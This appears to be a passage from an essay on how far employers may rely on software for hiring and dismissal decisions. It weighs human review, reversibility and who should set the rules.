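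Rejected applications are the hardest case for the graded position. They score badly on almost every test, but spending 15 minutes on each of the warehouse's 470 unread applications would take almost 120 hours. The employer could instead tell applicants that software ranked them and let any of them ask for a person to read their application. If one in ten asked, the reading would take about 12 hours. A person could also read a random sample of the rest and any applications on which two runs of the model disagree. Not every applicant would get a human decision, and an employer who adopts this approach should tell them so. Huq's standard of a well-tested machine fits here better than anywhere else, because the realistic alternative is a manager who stops reading after thirty applications.

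Dismissals are rare enough that a person can check the records, listen to the worker and then decide, within an hour or two. An employer who can't spare that time before ending someone's job is understaffed. Where waiting is dangerous, such as after a threat of violence, an agent could still act at once by taking the worker off the rota on full pay until someone has heard the case. Because the worker is still paid, this step is nearly reversible and the employer bears most of the cost of a mistake.

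People who believe that only a human may judge a human won't accept all of this, because they think a decision can be wrong simply because a machine made it, even if it is harmless and fully compensated. The position also has a practical weakness, since the employer grades the decisions and has an interest in calling them small and easy to reverse. Workers would be safer if someone else, such as a regulator or a union, drew up the list, and if moving a decision down the list required evidence about past mistakes.
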